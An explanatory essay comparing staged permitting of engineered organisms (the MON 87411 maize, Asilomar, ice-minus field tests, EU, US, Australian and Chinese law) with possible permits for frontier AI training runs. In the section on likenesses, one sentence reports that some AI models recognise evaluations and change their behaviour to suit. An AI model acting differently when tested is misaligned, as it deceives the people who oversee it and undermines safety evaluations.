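# Permitting frontier AI training runs in stages, on the model of engineered organisms

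## Staged permits, engineered organisms and training runs

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a living thing whose genetic material has been altered with laboratory techniques; laws differ on which techniques count. Such organisms have usually reached the market in three stages, and the developer needs someone's agreement at each. The first is contained use, in which developers work behind barriers meant to keep the organism away from people and the environment. The second is confined release, an outdoor field trial under conditions, such as isolation distances, that limit spread and let the developer destroy the organism afterwards. The third is commercial approval, which is permission to sell or grow the organism without trial conditions.

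Could a government permit the largest AI training runs in the same way, one stage at a time? A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The runs considered here produce frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), the law on releasing GMOs in Europe, contains the standard wording of the rule behind the stages. Under its "step by step" principle, containment loosens and the scale of release grows gradually, "but only if evaluation of the earlier steps" indicates that the next one can be taken. Each stage therefore ends at a stage gate, a decision point where an authority has to accept stated evidence before the work moves on, rather than automatically after a set time.

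### One maize plant on its way to market

One example is Monsanto's maize MON 87411, which resists corn rootworm, a group of beetles whose larvae eat maize roots. The plant makes a bacterial protein that poisons the larvae and a double-stranded RNA that switches off a gene they need to live. A third inserted gene lets the plant survive the weedkiller glyphosate.

*Petition for Determination of Nonregulated Status* (Ahmad, Bachman and colleagues, 2013) describes how Monsanto's scientists produced the maize line MON 87411. They cut immature embryos from an ear of maize and exposed them to Agrobacterium, a soil bacterium that can carry DNA into plant cells. They then grew the tissue on glyphosate, which held back the cells that had not taken up the new genes. They picked one transformed plant, from which the line descends, and self-pollinated it to produce more seed.

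At this stage the developer decides what to grow, provided the plant stays properly indoors. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates these plants through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), whose rules don't count every greenhouse as indoors. According to a 2002 volume from the National Academies Press, growing a regulated plant in a controlled greenhouse is not a release, but growing it in a standard greenhouse is. Moving the plant can also require permission, since APHIS's *Permit User Guide* (2025) covers imports and shipments between states as well as releases.

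To plant outdoors, the developer applies to APHIS for a permit or, for plants that pose fewer problems, uses a lighter procedure called notification. APHIS's *Quick Guide to Notification* sets six criteria for the plant and six performance standards for how the developer handles it. Wheat and sorghum do not qualify for notification because they need specific permit conditions to keep them confined. Maize is confined mostly by distance and timing, since its pollen can blow over a fence.

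Monsanto tested the trait's effectiveness at nine sites in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana in 2011, and at five in 2012. Its staff infested selected plants with more than 3,200 rootworm eggs each, then later dug them up, washed the roots and scored the damage from 0 (none) to 3 (all three rings of roots destroyed). In 2011 ordinary hybrids averaged 1.5 and MON 87411 averaged 0.13. In 2012 they averaged 1.06 and 0.07.

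The larger trials also needed a permit from a second agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, because the plant makes its own insecticide. The EPA requires an experimental use permit once field tests of a new pesticide cover 10 acres or more of land. Monsanto applied for one in May 2012 and received it in March 2013. The two agencies regulated the same plant under different triggers, meaning the features that bring something under a permit. A trigger can concern process (how someone made the organism) or product (what the organism is like). The USDA's trigger was genetic engineering together with a possible plant pest risk, and the EPA's was the insecticide.

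In October 2013 Monsanto asked APHIS to stop regulating the plant. Much of its case rested on comparison with ordinary maize. In one study, its scientists measured 78 components of grain and forage from crops grown at eight sites in Argentina. They could analyze 60 of these statistically and found significant differences in 12, each smaller than the variation among conventional hybrids. Monsanto also cited familiarity, which means knowing enough about an organism and its setting to judge the risk. Maize is familiar in this sense, since people have bred it for thousands of years and it cannot survive in the wild. But familiarity does not make an organism safe, since regulators can also be familiar with a noxious weed.

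APHIS's *Determination of Nonregulated Status for MON 87411 corn* granted the request. The agency found the plant unlikely to pose a plant pest risk and dropped its permit and notification requirements for MON 87411 and its descendants. APHIS (2015) published notice of the decision that October.

That still did not put seed on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews food and feed safety, and Monsanto had sent it a safety summary in November 2013. FDA reviews end in modest language. For MON 95275, a later maize from the Monsanto line, the agency wrote that it had "no further questions at this time". The EPA approved SmartStax Pro, the seed product that carries the MON 87411 trait, in 2017. The developer then waited for China's import certificate, which came in January 2021. Bayer (2021), which by then owned Monsanto, called the certificate the "final key authorization" and planned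 a US launch for 2022. In practice, the last approval came from a foreign ministry, and the planned launch was more than a decade after the first of those field trials.

Approval of a GMO can be divided into narrow steps, so calling one "approved" is unclear without saying who approved it and for what. The maize MON 95275 is an example. EPA's *Pesticide Experimental Use Permit; Receipt of Application; Comment Request* (2023) reported that Bayer wanted to test it on 4,285 acres across 27 states and Puerto Rico. EPA's *Notice of Pesticide* (2025) then registered it for breeding, seed increase and agronomic evaluation on up to 250,000 acres a year, but prohibited commercial planting. APHIS's *Bayer CropScience* (2026) announced that the USDA no longer regulated the plant.

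### How developers make a frontier model

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) says that "frontier" describes a position rather than a technology. Definitions vary, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Whatever the definition, developers make these models in roughly the same way.

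Training runs start with pre-training. At first the model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights (or parameters), have random values. The developer feeds it text cut into tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. At each point the function gives a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the correct token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the function can continue almost any text plausibly. Its skills aren't programmed by hand, which is a large part of why developers can't simply look them up afterwards.

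Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces attempts at tasks, such as a mathematical proof or a repair to a broken program, and a grader (a person, a piece of software or another model) scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This stage has become more important. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific review, describes capability improvements as coming increasingly from "post-training", the refinement that follows the main training on data.

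Developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations to check whether the model gives meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether it can act beyond human control. They compare the results with thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, by agreement with the companies.

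The company that made the model can then use it internally, for example to write code or run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen before a public release or without one. The two main forms of release are selling access while keeping the weights on the company's own servers, and publishing the weights for anyone to download.

Those two forms differ greatly because, for most purposes, the weights are the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without repeating the training. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take two terabytes, which fits on a disk a student could buy.

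### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For pre-training there is a simple estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the weights should change takes about four more.

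Take a model with one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The estimate counts only "active" weights because many large models send each token through only part of the network. A model that stores five trillion weights but uses one trillion for each token therefore gets the same estimate as a model that has one trillion and uses them all.

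*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-2's training at 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4's at 2 × 10^25. The model in the example would take about six times as much computation as GPT-4. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip would need about 9,500 years to train it, and 50,000 chips would need about ten weeks.

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, where the amount of computation depends on how many attempts the model produces and how long they are. Neither number appears in the formula. If a developer used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the true total in the example would be 2.4 × 10^26 operations, but the estimate would not change. This omission matters wherever a law uses a compute threshold, and California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning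 toward its threshold.

Still, the estimate would be useful to a permit office because it is available before the run starts, since the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance. As Belfield observes, people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment, and governments have turned to compute as a stand-in.

### Three likenesses

The comparison between training runs and engineered organisms did not come from nowhere. Three likenesses prompt it.

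Engineered organisms and AI models can both be copied, and both are hard to recall. Organisms copy themselves, and according to the European Union directive they may reproduce in the environment and cross national frontiers, with effects that may be irreversible. Somebody has to copy a model's weights, but that takes little effort, and a developer that has published its weights or had them stolen has no reliable way to get every copy back.

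Engineered organisms and AI models also behave differently in different surroundings. A plant that is harmless in one region may have wild relatives to cross with in another. European law requires a case-by-case assessment of each GMO, based on the organism and the environment that receives it, and calls for field tests in ecosystems the product could affect. For AI models, the surroundings include the test itself. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the same international review.

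Some effects appear only in use. The directive obliges companies to monitor GMOs after they reach the market for indirect, delayed or unforeseen effects, which implies that field trials will miss some. AI developers make a similar allowance. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes them as combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterward, so that the failure of any one does less damage.

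### Permission to train and permission to release

"Licensing frontier AI" can mean two different things, and much confusion comes from conflating them. Belfield separates them clearly.

A training permit is decided before the model exists. In Belfield's sketch, companies at first only notify the government of a planned run. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before they start, as with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The company could support its application with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Before training, the evidence would be the capabilities the company expects the model to have, the company's information security and its plans for testing. The run goes ahead only if the regulator is satisfied that the risks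 are low enough.

Once the model is finished and testers can examine it, the regulator decides whether to permit its release based on independent tests. If the results are unsatisfactory, the regulator could ask for further tests, stronger safeguards around the deployed model, or more post-training instead of refusing outright.

A regulator that refuses a release permit keeps the public from using the model, but the weights still exist and somebody could steal them. If the regulator refuses the training run instead, there are no weights to steal, but it has to base that decision on a forecast. If the forecast is too pessimistic, the model that would have shown the mistake will never exist.

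Internal deployment falls between the training and release permits. A company with permission to train could use the finished model on its own code and research for months before applying for release, or never apply. To cover that period, the system would need either conditions in the training permit or a separate permit for internal deployment.

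## 1973 to 1989: laboratory containment and the first field tests

In 1973 molecular biologists first spliced DNA from one microbe into another. The result was recombinant DNA, a molecule made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Nobody could yet engineer a crop plant, so the first worries were about laboratory work, especially with *Escherichia coli*. Most of these researchers used this bacterium to carry the new DNA, and its wild relatives live in the human gut.

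According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a historical essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the biologists feared that disease-causing bacteria might acquire genes for antibiotic resistance, or that harmless microbes might acquire cancer-causing genes. A technician could unknowingly swallow a few such cells and carry them home. The work also needed only benchtop equipment and was done in ordinary buildings in the middle of cities.

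In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and his colleagues published an open letter asking other researchers to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. The letter had no legal force, but researchers largely complied. In February 1975 Berg's group met with a much larger group, nearly all life scientists, at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California. The participants kept the most worrying experiments on hold and proposed that the rest go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, based its 1976 Guidelines on that proposal.

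### Two kinds of barrier

The Guidelines had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. These levels are now called Biosafety Levels 1 to 4, and AI developers have since borrowed the idea for their own safety levels.

- **P1** was an ordinary microbiology laboratory with careful habits. Staff worked on open benches, disinfected them and sterilized their waste.
- **P2** added limits on who could enter during experiments, and ventilated cabinets for any step likely to throw droplets into the air.
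- **P3** added controlled entry and lower air pressure inside, so that a leak would draw air in rather than push microbes out.
- **P4** meant a building or sealed suite of the kind used for the deadliest germs, with airlocks, gas-tight cabinets, showers on the way out and treatment of everything that left, including the air.

People make mistakes in even the best laboratories, so NIH added a biological barrier, a host that would die outside them. The lowest grade, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and no longer did well in the gut. For EK2, developers had to disable the strain further, until no more than one cell in 100 million would preserve the recombinant DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same, confirmed by tests in animals and people.

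Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama built the first well-known EK2 strain, χ1776. It cannot make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall that the human gut does not supply, so its cells burst when they start to grow there. Bile also kills it. But a tenth of a liter of dense culture can hold 10^11 bacteria, so a strain that only just met the EK2 standard of one survivor in 100 million could still leave about 1,000 live bacteria after a spill.

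NIH therefore assigned each experiment a pair of levels. The levels depended mostly on how closely the DNA's donor was related to humans, since tissue from a close relative is more likely to carry viruses that infect people. Unsorted DNA from adult primate tissue needed P4 with an EK2 host, or P3 with an EK3 host, so a laboratory could use a less secure room if it used a weaker bacterium. DNA from other mammals and birds needed P3 with EK2, and most plant DNA needed P2 with EK1. For DNA from harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* in nature, P1 with EK1 was enough. Researchers who had purified a fragment and shown that it was harmless could usually drop a level.

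A committee at each institution checked the laboratory and the containment level assigned to the experiment. The 1978 revision of the Guidelines required these institutional biosafety committees, which still exist, to include at least two members from outside the institution.

NIH also banned five kinds of experiment outright, including the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA. *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a D.C. Circuit appeals ruling that recounts this history, notes that NIH's director thought release was not yet feasible. He wrote that if release became feasible, the potential environmental impact would have to be considered before any release.

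### Why the rules loosened

NIH began to relax the Guidelines in 1978, persuaded by evidence that was nearly all about K-12. When volunteers swallowed the strain, it died out in their guts within days. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain, because causing disease takes many genes working together and K-12 lacks most of them. That year biologists also discovered that animal genes typically contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so DNA taken directly from an animal would rarely produce a working protein in a bacterium.

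In the most direct test of what people feared, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, into K-12 inside a P4 laboratory. They then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Polyoma infects mice at tiny doses, so the test was sensitive, but the mice almost never caught the virus from the bacteria.

Over the next few years NIH moved most E. coli K-12 experiments to the lowest containment level or exempted them, which was arguably the best application of the step-by-step principle.

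The evidence, though, covered only one weakened gut bacterium, indoors, so NIH could learn little from it about organisms that developers would choose because they thrive outdoors. The same 1978 revision nevertheless let NIH's director waive the ban on release. The director suggested that clearer standards for such waivers might follow, but they never did.

### What Asilomar left out

Asilomar is known as a case of scientists governing themselves well, but its critics think the organizers made the problem manageable by narrowing it. The organizers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this turned a broad dispute about the technology's control and purposes into a technical one about containment, which biologists were best placed to settle. Berg's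 defense was that the safety question was urgent and the others were still distant. That's a fair reason to limit the agenda of one meeting, but it doesn't justify leaving the same people in charge of the subject afterward.

In at least some cities, the public still gained a say. On the evening in June 1976 when NIH announced its Guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, and the research faced a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules that the city council would accept. The board heard from the scientists, staged public debates and asked for more than NIH did, including a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. The council passed the resulting ordinance in February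 1977. Public review did not end the research in Cambridge, which later became one of the centers of the biotechnology industry.

### Ice-minus: the first release

Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to use the director's new power. Some frost damage depends on bacteria such as *Pseudomonas syringae*, which is common on leaves and makes a protein on which ice crystals form. Without such a seed, water can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing. *Release and Behavior of Recombinant Bacteria in Field Studies* (Lindow, 1989) describes how his group traced the trait to a single gene, deleted part of it and put the broken version back into strains that colonize leaves well. The group hoped that these "ice-minus" bacteria, sprayed on young plants, would occupy the leaves before the ice-forming ones arrived.

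Lindow and his colleague Nickolas Panopoulos proposed a field test in 1982, and NIH's director approved it in June 1983. NIH had already approved two releases of engineered plants, but the researchers planning those releases had dropped both for practical reasons.

In September 1983 three environmental groups and two individuals sued. The best known was the Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin. The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. An agency must write either a full impact statement or a shorter assessment that explains why it doesn't need one. NIH had written a full statement for the 1976 Guidelines, which banned release, but not for the 1978 revision that made release possible.

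A district judge blocked the test on May 18, 1984, a week before its planned start. The appeals court upheld that order in 1985 but struck out a wider ban on NIH approving any other release. The judges found that NIH had not examined the risks closely enough, not that the bacteria were dangerous. A congressional subcommittee had already complained that NIH's advisory committee lacked the expertise and jurisdiction to judge environmental hazards. Rifkin also challenged the committee's secrecy. A news report in the archive of the Foundation on Economic Trends (1984) describes a court order that stopped the committee from discussing another company's ice-minus test in closed session.

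That company was Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS) of Oakland, which wanted to spray strawberries with its own ice-minus strains, trade-named Frostban. The EPA handled the case because it counted the bacteria as a pesticide. AGS notified the agency in November 1984, the agency asked for more data, and AGS applied for an experimental use permit in July 1985. The EPA (1985) granted it that November. The agency accepted evidence that the altered bacteria had no competitive advantage over natural ones outside the plot, that few would drift off it, that natural bacteria would far outnumber those that did, and that neither strain caused plant disease. AGS had to keep to 0.2 acres surrounded by a 15-meter strip of bare soil, take samples, possibly for a year or more, and let an EPA observer watch the spraying.

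It then emerged that AGS had already tested the bacteria outdoors, injecting them into trees on the roof of its building some months before the permit. The company had bypassed the permit process to run tests that were meant to supply part of the safety evidence for the permit. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment's appendix *Pending and Potential Planned Introductions of Genetically Engineered Organisms* (1988) describes these as tests of whether the bacteria caused disease, which the EPA itself had required.

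AGS officials argued that the bark had contained the bacteria. Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024) reports that the EPA disagreed, because microbes can leak out in sap and insects that feed on the sap can spread them. One tree had also developed a canker, which the company left out of its permit application. In March 1986, the agency proposed $20,000 in fines and suspended the permit until AGS repeated the tests indoors, where no permit was needed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules*. The final fine may have been lower, since the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* gives it as $13,000. Multinational Monitor's *Updates* (1986) quotes the company admitting to a "real lack of wisdom".

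The fine was small, and the suspension probably hurt AGS more. That same month, the company won a lawsuit when a federal court upheld the EPA's original decision to issue the permit (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). But AGS had lost its test site in Monterey County. It had not consulted local officials there, and the county's supervisors had banned the test. In February 1987, the EPA approved the experiment again, for a site that a government official described as "away from everything" (*EPA Expected Today to Again OK Altered Bacteria Test in State*, Los Angeles Times).

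### What happened in the fields

AGS sprayed its strawberries near Brentwood, California, on April 24, 1987, a few hours after vandals had uprooted plants in the plot. *Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) gives an eyewitness account. Julie Lindemann, an AGS scientist, did the spraying with a garden sprayer in under half an hour. She wore a white plastic suit and a respirator, which state officials required and the company considered overdramatic. About 60 vacuum pumps around the field drew in air to catch drifting bacteria. No problems had appeared by the end of the test, and treated plants taken back to the laboratory survived temperatures several degrees colder than untreated plants did.

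Five days later Lindow planted 2,000 treated potato pieces and 2,000 controls on half an acre near Tulelake, close to the Oregon border. His group later sprayed the young plants too. They had already compared the altered bacteria with their parent strains on some 65 plant species and found no difference in survival. Lindow cared more about this comparison than about predicting absolute numbers, which he considered impossible outdoors. If the altered strain behaved like its parent, decades of knowledge about the parent applied to it too.

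The group took about 80,000 samples that summer. They found very few bacteria more than 10 meters from the plot and never detected the altered strains on plants outside it. The bacteria stayed numerous on the treated potatoes for several weeks, and fewer of those plants suffered damage in several natural frosts. At the end of the season the researchers burned the plant tops, dug up the potatoes and sterilized them with steam. They could no longer detect the bacteria on the site afterward.

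This was good evidence that Lindow's laboratory tests had predicted the field results. It was weaker evidence about engineered microbes in general, although Lindow drew a general conclusion from this release and two others that year. The plot was tiny and surrounded by bare soil, and the altered strain had lost a gene rather than gained one. Strains with the same defect also occur in nature. Releasing an organism with a useful new ability would have been a much harder test.

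Frostban never reached the market. The years of delay also affected other developers. Mycogen, a San Diego company, engineered bacteria to make an insect poison and killed them before spraying, so the dead cells served as capsules for the poison. Its president told Baskin that this was "a technical solution to what is basically a social problem". It was also effective biological containment, since dead bacteria can't reproduce.

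### The Coordinated Framework

While the ice-minus disputes continued, the White House decided which agencies would review future biotechnology products. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) relied on existing statutes instead of creating new law. It argued that these statutes were mostly adequate, that they offered protection sooner than new legislation could, and that no single law would easily fit drugs, foods and pesticides alike. A product's use therefore determined which agency reviewed it. The FDA took foods and drugs, the USDA took plants and animals, and the EPA took microbial pesticides and many other microbes. Where several agencies had jurisdiction, one led the review.

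The drafters described research as moving from the laboratory to the greenhouse, then to small field trials and full ones, with less containment at each step "as the investigator determines the safety and efficacy" of the work. That wording leaves the decision to the investigator, except where some other rule required a permit. The agencies also hadn't agreed on a definition of "release into the environment", and the drafters accepted that definitions would vary for the time being, which was strange after the rooftop affair.

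The USDA regulated engineered plants under older statutes on plant pests, which fitted them awkwardly. *The Regulation of Genetically Engineered Plants* (Earp, 1994) explains that most engineered plants fell under these statutes only because they contained some genetic material from a pest. A plant without any could escape review. In 1986, the Wisconsin company Agracetus planted 200 tobacco seedlings in the first approved field test of an engineered plant. The test attracted little of the controversy that surrounded ice-minus.

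Environmentalists wanted a simpler system. Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund thought the EPA should regulate the whole industry, since protecting the environment was its job. Rifkin's foundation challenged the Coordinated Framework in court and lost in December 1986. Fogleman worried in *Regulating Science* (1987) that the agencies' new regulations would be too rigid. NIH had been able to revise its Guidelines as the science advanced, whereas the USDA and the EPA had to go through formal rulemaking to change theirs.

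*Biotechnology*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the agencies' approvals depended on specific field conditions and generally required a plan for unexpected harm, and that the agencies could stop an experiment if necessary.

### Three questions before a field test

The agencies still needed a way to sort proposed field tests by risk. They commissioned one from the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and the result was the National Research Council's *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* (1989). Its committee boiled the decision down to three questions:

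1. **Is the introduction familiar?** If the organism, the trait and the setting are essentially similar to past introductions, and those carried negligible risk, the test can go ahead under established practice.
2. **If it isn't familiar, can the experimenters confine it?**
3. **What would probably happen if it spread or persisted anyway?** The answer, together with the one on confinement, determines how risky the test is and how strict the conditions should be.

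A company might want to grow an acre of maize in Iowa with a gene for resistance to a weedkiller. Maize is familiar, as Monsanto later argued for MON 87411, and by 1989 breeders had produced herbicide-resistant crops by older methods. The plant has no wild relatives in Iowa to cross with. It therefore passes the first question, and the company can test it as breeders test any new maize. In Mexico, where maize grows beside its wild relative teosinte, the same plant might fail the first question, and the experimenters would have to consider confinement. The committee wrote only about the continental United States for this sort of reason.

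In the 1980s Monsanto inserted the gene for an insect poison into *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that lives on maize roots, and proposed to plant 27,000 coated seeds on one acre in each of two years. The bacterium and the poison were each already known, and gardeners had used *Bacillus thuringiensis*, the source of the poison, for decades. But a living root bacterium that kept making the poison in the soil was new, so it is hard to call the introduction familiar. Confinement was also doubtful. Monsanto had removed the enzyme that would let the inserted gene jump to another place in the DNA, which reduced one danger, but nobody can fence in soil bacteria or pull them up.

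That makes the third question the most important. Would the bacteria outlast the maize, and would they poison insects the company did not want to kill? The EPA had asked for more greenhouse and toxicity tests, and in 1987 Monsanto put the project on hold.

The committee was confident about crops. A single breeder might plant 50,000 genetic types in a year, and American breeders had planted hundreds of millions over the century. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the National Academies' chapter on plants, the members reported that they could document no case in which a plant had escaped from a test plot of an acre or less and caused problems in natural ecosystems. They thought local committees could oversee 95 percent or more of the research. The record is impressive, but breeders mostly watch the crop, and a gene that spreads to a wild plant nearby is easy to miss. Three of the seven members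 of the plant subcommittee had company affiliations, one of them with Monsanto, according to the National Research Council's membership list. All nine members of the microbe subcommittee worked at universities.

### Why microbes are harder to confine

The plant subcommittee treated control and possible effects as separate steps, but the microbe subcommittee considered them together, because bacteria are harder to control and researchers in 1989 had much less experience of releasing them on purpose. Plant breeders can remove flowers, use sterile varieties, cage plants or sow when nothing nearby is in bloom, and they can dig the plants up if something looks wrong. Bacteria are invisible, multiply quickly, travel on wind, water and insects, and sometimes pass genes to other species.

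EPA researchers in Gulf Breeze, Florida, proposed building the barrier into the organism again, as Curtiss had done with χ1776. They designed a "suicide" system for bacteria that clean up a toxic chemical. While the chemical is present, the bacterium makes one enzyme that breaks it down and another that shields the cleanup gene from a DNA-cutting enzyme. Once the chemical runs out, the shielding stops and the cutting enzyme destroys the gene. The bacterium may survive, but without its engineered ability to break down the chemical.

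This works only where people want the engineered trait to disappear. Lindow pointed out that many farm uses need the trait to persist, because a microbe that protects a plant has to survive for as long as the pest does. An outdoor product as fragile as χ1776 would not be effective.

### Product or process?

The committee repeated a principle from a 1987 Academy report, that reviewers should judge an organism by its traits and the environment it will enter, not by the method that produced it. The argument is that a gene for herbicide resistance does the same thing in a field whether it arrived by crossing or by splicing. Splicing also usually adds one or a few known genes, while crossing two plants shuffles thousands that nobody has characterized.

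While the recombinant ice-minus bacteria were held up in court, both Lindow and AGS field-tested frost-preventing bacteria that they had made with older, cruder mutation methods that regulators largely ignored. AGS was also selling natural ice-forming bacteria to ski resorts for making snow. In an opinion piece from the Pacific Research Institute, the person who wrote the FDA's analysis of the test complains that the recombinant strain faced its long review only because of the technique used to make it. The complaint seems right on this narrow point.

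The technique may still matter. The committee conceded that the new methods were powerful enough that they could produce plants with unfamiliar traits, and that such plants needed oversight until people could predict their behavior. In *The Planned Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, the ecologists Tiedje, Colwell and colleagues (1989) agreed that an organism's biological properties should determine how closely it is scrutinized. But they expected engineered organisms to get closer scrutiny in many cases, because only the new methods can produce some new combinations of traits.

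A regulator also has to decide which organisms to review before it has examined them. A developer can say immediately whether it used gene splicing, but a review is often needed to find out whether a trait is unfamiliar or risky. A rule based on process will cover some harmless organisms, probably including ice-minus. A rule based on product avoids this, but someone, often the developer, must then make the first judgment about risk.

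## 1990 to 2003: the stages written into law

The National Research Council's committee could only advise, but in April 1990 the European Community wrote stages into law, with one directive on the contained use of engineered microorganisms and another on the release of any engineered organism. The European Union replaced the second in 2001 with Directive 2001/18/EC, which is still in force. The United States had required permits for field trials since 1987 and added lighter procedures during the 1990s. Australia passed its Gene Technology Act in 2000, and China adopted a regulation on engineered farm organisms in 2001.

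Under all four systems, a developer moves from the laboratory to the field and then to the market, but the requirements along the way vary a good deal.

### Work behind barriers

In European law, "releasing" an organism means introducing it into the environment without specific containment measures to limit its contact with people and nature. As in the United States, a greenhouse may therefore count as contained or as a release, depending on whether it has such measures.

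The contained-use directive covers only microorganisms. Since a 1998 amendment, it has required laboratories to sort their work into four risk classes. For class 1 work, where the risk is negligible, a laboratory can start once it has notified the national authority of its premises. For classes 3 and 4, it needs written consent. The European Union directive of 2001 deals more briefly with plants and animals. A developer can pass them to another laboratory without marketing approval, as long as the containment there follows the same principles as the contained-use directive.

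Australia begins with a ban. Under the Australian Government's *Gene Technology Act 2000* (2000), it is an offense to deal with a GMO unless the work falls into an authorized category. A Gene Technology Regulator decides on licenses, and nobody, ministers included, may direct the Regulator to grant or refuse a particular one. OGTR's *Types of GMO dealings*, a guide from the Regulator's office, describes three categories of contained work:

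- Exempt dealings carry very low risk and appear on a list in the regulations. They need no license, though a biosafety committee at the institution generally confirms that the work qualifies.
- Notifiable low-risk dealings need an assessment by that committee before they start. They take place in a facility that the Regulator has certified or approved in writing.
- Everything else indoors needs a license for dealings "not involving intentional release". This often means work with disease-causing organisms, or with genes for toxins or cancer.

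UNSW's *Containment Facilities Requirements*, the university's guide for its own researchers, lists making a new virus more virulent than its parent strain as an example of licensed work. The Regulator has 90 working days to assess such an application, and the whole process can take six months. So an Australian laboratory may need a license for an experiment it never intends to take outside, because the experiment could be dangerous if the barriers failed.

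Someone who knowingly or recklessly works with a GMO without authorization faces up to two years in prison. The maximum is five years if the work caused or was likely to cause significant damage and the person intended that or was reckless about it. For a lesser offense, punishable by a fine, prosecutors don't have to prove that the person knew the work was unauthorized. The ban also applies to people who acquire a GMO by accident, since they need permission to destroy it. The Australian Government's *Gene Technology Amendment Act 2007* (2007) added provisions for these "inadvertent dealings".

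The USDA takes nearly the opposite approach and, as with Monsanto's MON 87411, mostly leaves developers alone while a plant stays properly indoors.

### The first plantings

For a research release in Europe, the developer sends a dossier to the authority of the country where the trial will take place. The dossier describes the organism, the site and any wild relatives nearby, and includes an environmental risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for further information. Public consultation can add at most 30 days. The developer cannot start the trial without written consent, even if the deadline passes. Other governments can comment on a summary, but the host country decides.

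After the trial, the developer reports any results that bear on risk, especially those about products it plans to sell later. If new information about risk emerges during the trial, the authority can change the conditions or stop the trial.

The directive's preamble calls for the scale of release to grow gradually, but its articles set no sizes. China's regulation comes closer to doing so. Von Kries and Winter, in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle*, a legal study from 2011, quote its three trial stages:

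1. Restricted field testing is small in scale and takes place in a contained system or under controlled conditions.
2. Enlarged field testing is medium in scale and takes place under natural conditions, with safety measures.
3. Productive testing is large in scale and comes just before commercial growing.

A developer reports to the national agriculture authority when it wants to take an engineered organism out of the laboratory, and it must submit the results of each stage when it seeks consent for the next. A European developer needs consent for a research release and then for marketing, so the law leaves the steps in between to the authority's judgment.

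In the United States a developer can take one of two routes to a field trial. APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025) sets out the rules for both, which came back into force after a court struck down their replacement in 2024. One route is a permit, which the developer must apply for at least 120 days before the trial. The application must describe how the plant differs from its parent, the design of the experiment, the safeguards against escape at every destination and how the developer will dispose of the plants. APHIS then sets conditions. The developer must report an accidental release orally at once and in writing within 24 hours. If the plant differs substantially from its description in the application, the developer must tell APHIS within five working days. It must also submit a report on any harmful effects within six months of the end of the trial.

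The other route is notification, which APHIS introduced in 1993 for six crops. At least 30 days before the trial, the developer writes to APHIS to identify the plant, the site and the size of the trial, and certifies that it will meet the performance standards. These standards specify results, such as that neither the plants nor their offspring may persist in the environment, and that the developer must deal with "volunteers", the plants that sprout from leftover seed in later seasons. A design standard would prescribe the method, such as a minimum distance from the nearest maize field. APHIS can refuse to acknowledge a notification, in which case the developer has to apply for a permit.

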